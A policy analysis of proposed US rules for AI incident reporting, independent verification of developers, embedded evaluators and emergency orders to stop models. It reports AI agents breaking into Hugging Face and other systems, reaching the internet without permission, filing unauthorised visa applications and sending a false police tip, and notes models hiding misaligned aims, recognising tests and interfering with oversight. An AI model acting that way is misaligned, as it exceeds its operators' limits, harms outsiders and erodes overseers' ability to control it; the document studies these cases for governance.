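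Legislators could borrow a definition from voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. OpenAI's case fits this definition well, but Anthropic's fits only if the models went beyond their instructions. That is a more useful question to debate than whether anyone was injured.

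Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, OpenAI would very likely have had to report to the Department of Commerce, because its agents gained unauthorised access to systems. The bill has an exception for tests, but the developer must show that the test alone elicited the behaviour and was designed to do so, that the model was not in production deployment, and that the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI's test called for hacking, but not of OpenAI's own network or another company. Anthropic could make a better case for the exception, though it would still have to show that its models would not behave similarly in ordinary use. Both companies might have had to report anyway, because the bill separately covers advanced hacking abilities.

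The sponsors of the **AI Kill Switch Act** introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the incident as a reason. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill, because it excludes testing. One could argue that the test ended where Hugging Face's network began. Even then, the bill might not apply, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not offer to anyone. Anthropic's incidents also arose from tests, so the bill would probably miss them too.

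In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the intrusion into Hugging Face. It would probably not cover a case Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model acted without authority but did not break into anything. When it could not load a practice copy of a government form, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

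### When the deadline starts to run

Deadlines normally run from when the developer discovers an incident, so the starting date can matter more than the number of days allowed. The table shows when a report on the Hugging Face intrusion would have been due for each date on which OpenAI might have known enough for the deadline to start.

| What OpenAI knew | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
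| Late May: a team sees agents communicating and reaching the internet | About 1 June | First week of June | Second week of June |
| 5 July: the company opens a security incident | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: staff make the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August |

If discovery is dated to 20 July, a report would have been due two days after OpenAI went public, even under the 72-hour rule. If it is dated to 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official would then have had a chance to prevent the break-in, but only by understanding the report and acting on it within three days.

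The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline runs from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The drafters do not specify whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, one team had seen the warning signs in May, but the leaders of the July response did not know their significance. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company gains time by passing bad news upwards slowly. A drafter could count the knowledge of any employee responsible for running or monitoring the model, and require the company to have a procedure for passing on what those employees observe.

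Short reporting deadlines also don't speed up detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed it in late September and notified the department in early October, Hoefer reports. Even a 72-hour rule would have allowed the two months that passed before Anthropic noticed. A company that monitors its models less carefully also has fewer incidents to report. A reporting rule therefore needs a monitoring duty as well, and OpenAI's proposed amendment at least includes one.

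Drafters should also consider who is likely to learn of a failure first. In Anthropic's July case, a testing partner helped set up the environment, but the duties in these rules fall on developers. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI understood it, but did not know whose model was responsible. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let members of the public submit reports, so a victim or a testing firm could file one. However, neither the FRONTIER Act's reporting section nor the AI Incident Reporting Act requires a developer to tell the victim, who usually needs to know most urgently.

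### Too few reports or too many

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their July incidents voluntarily, so some observers doubt that companies need a legal duty to report incidents. However, outsiders cannot tell what a company has left out of a voluntary disclosure. Mission Local cites a later Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face case, but they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in late May and the alert of 19 July. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was already asking OpenAI for far more detail three days after the first announcement.

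Under federal policy, reporting is still mostly voluntary. A Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create a voluntary reporting system. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. But Congress has not passed a reporting law. The FRONTIER Act may change. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-sponsor, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

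A reporting rule can also be so broad that it floods the government with reports. California's emergency office defends SB 53 by arguing that the law should not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Models often cheat on tasks in minor ways, for example by finding answers on a public website. Suppose a developer runs a million training and test episodes a week, and an agent tries to get around a restriction in one of every thousand. A rule that covered each attempt would require 1,000 reports a week from that company alone. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes close to such a rule because its clause on evading oversight has no minimum level of severity, though Commerce could set one in its guidelines.

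The risk of missing a serious incident is a reason to make reporting requirements broad, since the office that receives the reports can discard trivial ones. This holds only while staff have time to find the serious reports among the rest. In their study of SB 53, Singer and colleagues count how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

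A better rule would have developers sort incidents before reporting them. They would report within days if anyone stole a model's weights, or if a model entered an outsider's system, gained internet access they had denied it, or deceived them about what it was doing. They would count the attempts their controls stopped and submit the totals every three months, with the summaries of internal risk that large developers must already send to California. The totals would show officials whether attempts were becoming more common. Developers would combine related events, such as attacks by 700 agents on the same company, into one report.

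### What a useful report contains

Under the FRONTIER Act, a report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, unless officials add requirements later. OpenAI could have complied with little more than "20 July, loss of control, internal use". SB 53 adds only a short, plain statement of what happened. The AI Incident Reporting Act calls for the date of discovery, known causes, any safeguard that failed and the implications for public safety, with further reports as the developer learns more. Allowing later reports suits a fast deadline, because a company rarely understands an incident within a week. If a report shows an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs.

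With that much detail, a regulator can warn other developers about a safeguard that has failed and ask evaluators to test other systems for the same behaviour. It can also match reports from different companies. If OpenAI had told a regulator about escaping agents in early July, the regulator would have had a lead when Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI system on 16 July.

A candid, detailed report also exposes the company to legal risk because it records what failed and when engineers knew about it. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The FRONTIER Act would restrict access to reports, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and the act's reporting section does not bar their use as evidence. The AI Incident Reporting Act would keep reports out of court cases against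 the developer that filed them. People could still sue over the incident using evidence obtained elsewhere, and Commerce could subpoena records to check that the developer had followed the reporting rule.

Protecting developers from lawsuits is a reasonable way to encourage candour, but the bill also bars governments from using reported information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to respond to or prevent a risk to public safety. Even so, a developer could contest an order to fix its test environment by arguing that the regulator had learned of the fault only from the developer's report. A drafter could keep the ban on using reports in lawsuits but state explicitly that a regulator may rely on them to order repairs or restrict a model.

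## Choosing who checks the developers

A reporting rule reveals only the failures that a developer notices and admits to. To find the rest, a government needs someone to examine the developer's claims before anything goes wrong. That could be the developer's own staff, an auditor it hires, an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the government, or government evaluators who work inside the company.

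| Checker | Who pays | Access | What it can conclude | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The developer | Whatever the company lets them see | Whether its models meet its own standards | Managers, and the public after redaction |
| Hired auditor, under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, but not according to the result | Whatever the audit reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | The developer, which publishes a redacted report |
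| Licensed IVO, under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |
| Government evaluators inside the company | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Set by law, and potentially as wide as an employee's | Whatever the law asks them to judge | The regulator |

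### Developers checking themselves

Developers know their systems best and already do most of the checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how detailed an internal check can be. It gives eight claims to support its conclusion that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than its staff believe.

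Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, contractors' conversations had run without the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Both disclosures are to the company's credit, but the second shows that a basic safeguard can be missing for most of a year even at a company that takes the subject seriously.

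Internal checks can also miss problems until an outsider asks for the evidence. Anthropic found the break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity. In August, while assembling transcripts it had to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

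### Compliance audits and adequacy reviews

An outside checker can assess whether a developer follows its safety framework, or whether the framework is any good. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, compares these two tasks to marking an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer.

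The bill gives the easier task to the auditors that large developers must hire every year. A developer that promises only to "consider" its test results would pass such an audit by discussing them at a meeting. Very large developers must also retain an IVO, which judges whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods to the Commerce Department, which must find every element of the plan adequate.

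In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, each step of the IVO's review has a deadline. If an IVO submitted a report on 1 March, the latest dates would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to Commerce and the developer |
| 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
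| 31 March | The developer files a summary with Commerce, including the opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report |
| 1 September | The IVO submits its next report |

Commerce has the full report from the first day, so it can act before the developer answers. If an IVO later concludes that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. Commerce can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

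These reviews cover a company's internal use of its models as well as its products. METR (2026) came to favour a similar approach in a June progress report, arguing that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A check at release would have missed the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

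The bill's weak point is that it sets no penalty for rejecting an IVO's advice, although a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or misses a filing faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Unless Commerce writes rules that make corrections mandatory, a developer whose IVO finds its safeguards inadequate could publish a redacted copy of the opinion and carry on without fixing them, as long as the risk is not imminent. A drafter could require the developer to adopt the recommended correction, or an equally effective one, within a fixed period.

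The system would also take a long time to start. Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first IVO on the day it finished, the companies would have until mid-2028 to retain one, and the first reports might not arrive until the end of 2028.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge safeguards by whether they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill tells them to consider both the probability and the size of each. A simple way to apply this is to pass a model if

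B > p × L

where B is the value of the expected benefits, L is the loss if a catastrophe happens, and p is the probability of that catastrophe with the safeguards in place.

In an invented example, a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.5%, the point at which the expected loss equals the benefits. At 0.1% the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, while at 5% it is $500 billion and the model fails.

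Informed people disagree by much more than this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from any AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. There is no more reliable way to estimate the risk from a single model, so two competent IVOs could examine the same model and safeguards and reach opposite verdicts.

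The standard also doesn't specify which benefits count. If customers could get $45 billion of the $50 billion from models already on sale, the new model would add only $5 billion, and it would fail even at a probability of 0.1%. If an IVO counted the full value instead, a profitable enough model could pass at almost any level of risk; one worth $600 billion would pass at 5%. Everyone would bear that risk, though much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers.

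A model can also pass without a safeguard that is clearly worth having. If the probability in the original example were 0.4%, the expected loss would be $40 billion and the model would pass. Another safeguard might cost $1 billion and cut the probability to 0.1%, preventing $30 billion in expected losses. The developer could still decline to install it because the model already meets the standard. A drafter could close this gap by also requiring any safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

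King is right that detailed technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. The bill's aim of weighing benefits against risks is also reasonable, because a rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk would prohibit every frontier model. But the result depends so heavily on one disputed probability that IVOs should have to publish the range they used and the point at which their verdict would change.

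### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary checks. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, and on 3 December they agreed on dates with the administration, as CNA (2026) reported.

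| Layer | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
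| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | The companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord's main advantage is speed, since companies could have auditors in place well over a year before the FRONTIER Act could require an IVO. It also explicitly covers alignment during training, when a model is still inside the company.

The auditors' task, however, is only to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is closer to a compliance audit than to a judgement that the controls are sufficient. The auditors report to the board committee, and the four commitments include no promise to share the findings with the government or the public. Each company also chooses its own auditor, because the Accord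 sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so some auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. This could solve the last problem, but Crowell & Moring warn that it may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A law could resolve this by having a public body set the standards. The signatories said only that it might make sense to put their commitments into law as the technology evolves.

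### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in the company's offices can follow a training run as it happens and ask an engineer why an alert went unanswered, while an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators this kind of ongoing access. By mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they normally cannot see the models' architecture.

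Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

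Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because outsiders cannot see the risks in time. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A bank examiner works for an authority that can demand documents and order changes, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and too few staff for the job.

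Government evaluators would have the authority that METR lacks. They would not depend on the developer's goodwill, and they could read trade secrets without having to publish them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has called for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A legislature could adopt his plan without placing anyone permanently inside a company. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies that build the most powerful systems, Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported.

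Embedding evaluators in companies has drawbacks, whoever employs them. People who share an office for years tend to adopt their colleagues' assumptions, so a drafter should rotate evaluators between companies. Government evaluators may also face pressure from politicians who want a national champion to succeed, and the public may learn less from them than from METR, which can publish. One way to combine full access with public reporting is to give government evaluators that access and require an outside body to publish a review.

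### What a check can establish about alignment

The clearest published example of an outside opinion on alignment is METR's October review of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

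The reason for the "low" rating matters more to a regulator than the rating itself. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe even if it has bad goals, but this protection shrinks with each more capable model. An opinion based on weakness therefore has to be renewed for every model, while one based on good evidence of alignment might carry over to the next.

Anthropic also withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report therefore had too favourable an impression of one of the main safeguards, and only someone with access to the private version could correct it.

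The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, did not have the employee-level access that the company announced that month, and had agreed that it could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing. In response to the company's comments, METR made minor wording changes and clarifications and changed some of its methodology, but did not alter its conclusions.

The public does not necessarily learn more when an evaluator gets more access. METR had extensive access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. That may be a fair compromise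 between secrecy and openness, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because the IVO's full report goes to Commerce, which can also decide whether a redaction in the public version is justified.

Any competent checker can verify the answers to some questions about control. Evaluators can try the shutdown procedure, attempt to get out of a test environment, or measure what share of a model's activity the company monitors. Anthropic acknowledged in filings for its stock market listing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. An IVO could measure that gap and check six months later whether it had narrowed.

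Goals are much harder to check, since a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic warns in its filing that more capable models have become better at concealing misaligned aims, and that AI systems have tried to interfere with the mechanisms used to grade or oversee models. Even without deception, results may not apply elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test settings.

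The amount of evidence is another difficulty. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for review. At five minutes each, people would need more than 400 working years to read these, so Anthropic used Claude. An IVO would also need AI systems, but according to the filing, AI systems that assess other models have behaved in misaligned ways. The IVO could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and having people read a random sample.

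These limits should affect how a law words the opinion it requires from an IVO. Nobody can currently certify that a frontier model is aligned, so checkers required to do so would either refuse or give false assurance. A checker can state which misaligned behaviours it looked for and did not find, how well the safeguards would work if the model had bad goals, and how much the conclusion depends on the model's limited abilities. METR's reviewers in effect gave this kind of opinion.

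Outside reviews can also improve a developer's case. In early 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version that the company sent in March. The process was similar for part of Anthropic's February risk report, and METR (2026) expected the company to change the public text in line with its updated review. Correcting a weak argument before others rely on it is a large part of the purpose of an outside check, although critics can call this collaboration too cosy.

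### Conflicts of interest and auditor shopping

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay both their auditors and their IVOs. The bill bars them from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. It has no such clause for IVOs and leaves the details to conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce would write. In October, Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, which would require evaluators to register with Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that companies could pay these evaluators, but again could not make the fee depend on the result.

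A ban on payment by result doesn't remove the problem, because a checker that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave their top grade to many securities that later collapsed. IVOs would face even more of this pressure, since very few companies are large enough to need one and losing a single client could ruin an IVO.

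Financial auditors went through a similar scandal in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, giving the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. The White House Accord borrows the idea of an independent board committee. An AI law should also copy the ban on consulting, because a firm that helps a developer write its safety framework should not then judge that framework.

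Refusing fees only partly protects an evaluator's independence. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome conclusions counts against the suspicion that it is captured. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own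 early warning threshold. However, this independence depends on METR's character, and a law also has to work with less scrupulous evaluators.

Supporters reply that competition and licensing will keep IVOs honest. King argues that no developer wants an assessor with a reputation for incompetence, and that an IVO that does biased or shoddy work will lose its licence. The licence is a real incentive, because Commerce must revoke it if models that the IVO verified fail the bill's standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make.

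Reputation is a weaker safeguard, because an assessor's mistakes about rare disasters are rarely discovered. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careless IVO approves a company whose models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There is a 90% chance of no catastrophe for ten years, in which time the IVO looks just as good as a careful competitor and is probably faster and cheaper. The bill allows Commerce to have a second IVO repeat some assessments, which could expose the careless one sooner.

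Victims could do little to punish carelessness either, because the bill makes IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and an IVO that followed the rules cannot be guilty of it. IVOs do need some protection, since no small firm could survive a claim for trillions of dollars or insure itself against one. But capping an IVO's liability at some multiple of its fees would protect it enough and still make negligence expensive.

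The most direct remedy for shopping is to take the choice away from the developer. Commerce could collect the fees and assign IVOs itself, similar to Anthropic's June proposal for random assignment among the best evaluators. Developers could no longer pick an assessor who knows their systems, and there would be less of the competition King values. IVOs could still compete for good ratings from Commerce, and that would reward rigour more reliably than competing to please the companies they assess.

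### The shortage of qualified people

Any of these remedies needs enough assessors to choose from. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Outside researchers often depend on those companies for computing power. A government agency would have to hire from the same small group, so replacing IVOs with one would not end the shortage.

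If only a few IVOs qualify, developers may wait months for an assessment, and Commerce may hesitate to revoke the licence of an assessor it cannot replace. The FRONTIER Act has provisions for some of this. It would let IVOs subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are. California has also begun to build up the profession. In September Newsom signed one law setting standards for IVOs and another creating a registry of evaluators.

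Strict independence rules make the shortage of qualified assessors worse. A ban on assessors who have ever worked for an AI company would exclude many of the people best able to recognise a misleading test result. Lawmakers could instead bar assessors from owning shares in any AI developer, reviewing a former employer until several years after leaving it, or taking a job with a company soon after assessing it.

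## Deciding who can stop a model, and on what grounds

An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw can only report it, so someone else needs the authority to keep the model off the market or switch it off. The European Commission has had the power to restrict a model's market access since August 2026. No US statute was written for this purpose, but in June the Trump administration used a law meant for something else to force a company to withdraw two models.

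Someone drafting a law on stopping AI models has several choices. The law can require approval before release (licensing), or let developers release freely and allow the government to intervene afterwards. It can give the decision to an official, who can act quickly, or to a judge, who has less to gain from hurting a particular company. It can require the government to prove that a disaster is near, or require the developer to show that its model is safe enough. It can cover only the models a company releases, or also those it uses internally.

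An official who must prove imminent danger before stopping a model will depend on evidence that the developer holds, so a demanding standard of proof works only if the law also has strong reporting and checking rules.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which normally happens before public release. Agencies would decide in a classified process how good at hacking a model must be to be covered, so a developer might have to ask the government whether its model was covered.

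The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or permit requirement. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute to support it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Ten days later, before the review existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its new Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that this amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Anthropic also had to withdraw Mythos 5, the model that Fable 5 is the public version of. The administration was worried about a security vulnerability, and people disagreed about how serious it was.

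Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to re-evaluate, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

OpenAI faced the same policy without receiving a formal order. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the approach an opaque, "almost vibes-based system". The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined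 to publish it.

In October an analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. The label fits because developers now had good reason to think they needed permission before selling a model. Anthropic had lost access to its own market for 19 days, and OpenAI had limited a release because officials asked. After that, skipping the review was a large risk for a company, even though the review was officially voluntary.

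People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published *What Should Be Done* (2026), had predicted it when Trump signed the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

Unlike an ordinary licensing system, this one has no publicly known standard, deadline for decisions or way to appeal. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the system includes one useful part, a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous.

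The administration's defenders can reply that the danger may have been real and that export controls were the quickest tool available. Bullock, of the think tank the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that the decision may have been wise. But he objects that officials had to improvise with doubtful authority and gave the company no due process, which is a reason for Congress to grant a proper power by law before the next case.

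### Licences for models and charters for companies

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would turn the informal system into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that advanced models would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before release, and that IVOs would do the testing. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

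The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the same week, would go further. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to halt models in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

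The American AI Security Act, proposed by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, is a milder version of licensing. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, extendable once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model that tends to evade its operators would pass unless it also showed one of those abilities.

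Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license companies as well as models. Under her National AI Charter Act, a framework that she has not yet turned into a bill, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds these details:

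- charters would come up for reapproval every ten years
- high-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release
- companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order
- executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

Unlike a licence for one model, a charter gives the government influence over a company's conduct between releases. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the idea because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before doing business. But revoking a charter would close the whole company, so officials would hesitate to do it over a single bad model. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many ordinary businesses would need a charter.

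### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers free to release models but let the Commerce Secretary intervene when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could order any frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety framework, to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An order could also be partial, covering only one feature or one group of users. The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), sets out two stages.

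The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. If Commerce served a provisional order on 1 March, the latest dates would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | The developer requests a hearing |
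| 10 April | Commerce holds the hearing and rules on the request |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses unless Commerce has issued a final order |
| 14 July | The final order lapses unless Commerce renews it |

Commerce can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. At the hearing, Commerce must show adequate evidence for the order. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and Commerce must answer within 14 days.

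An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by renaming the model. Anyone who wilfully defies an order faces up to ten years in prison.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until Commerce has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. If Commerce lets the provisional order lapse, no court ever decides whether it was lawful. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole June episode. Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have asked for a hearing, but the hearing officer would have worked for the department that issued the order.

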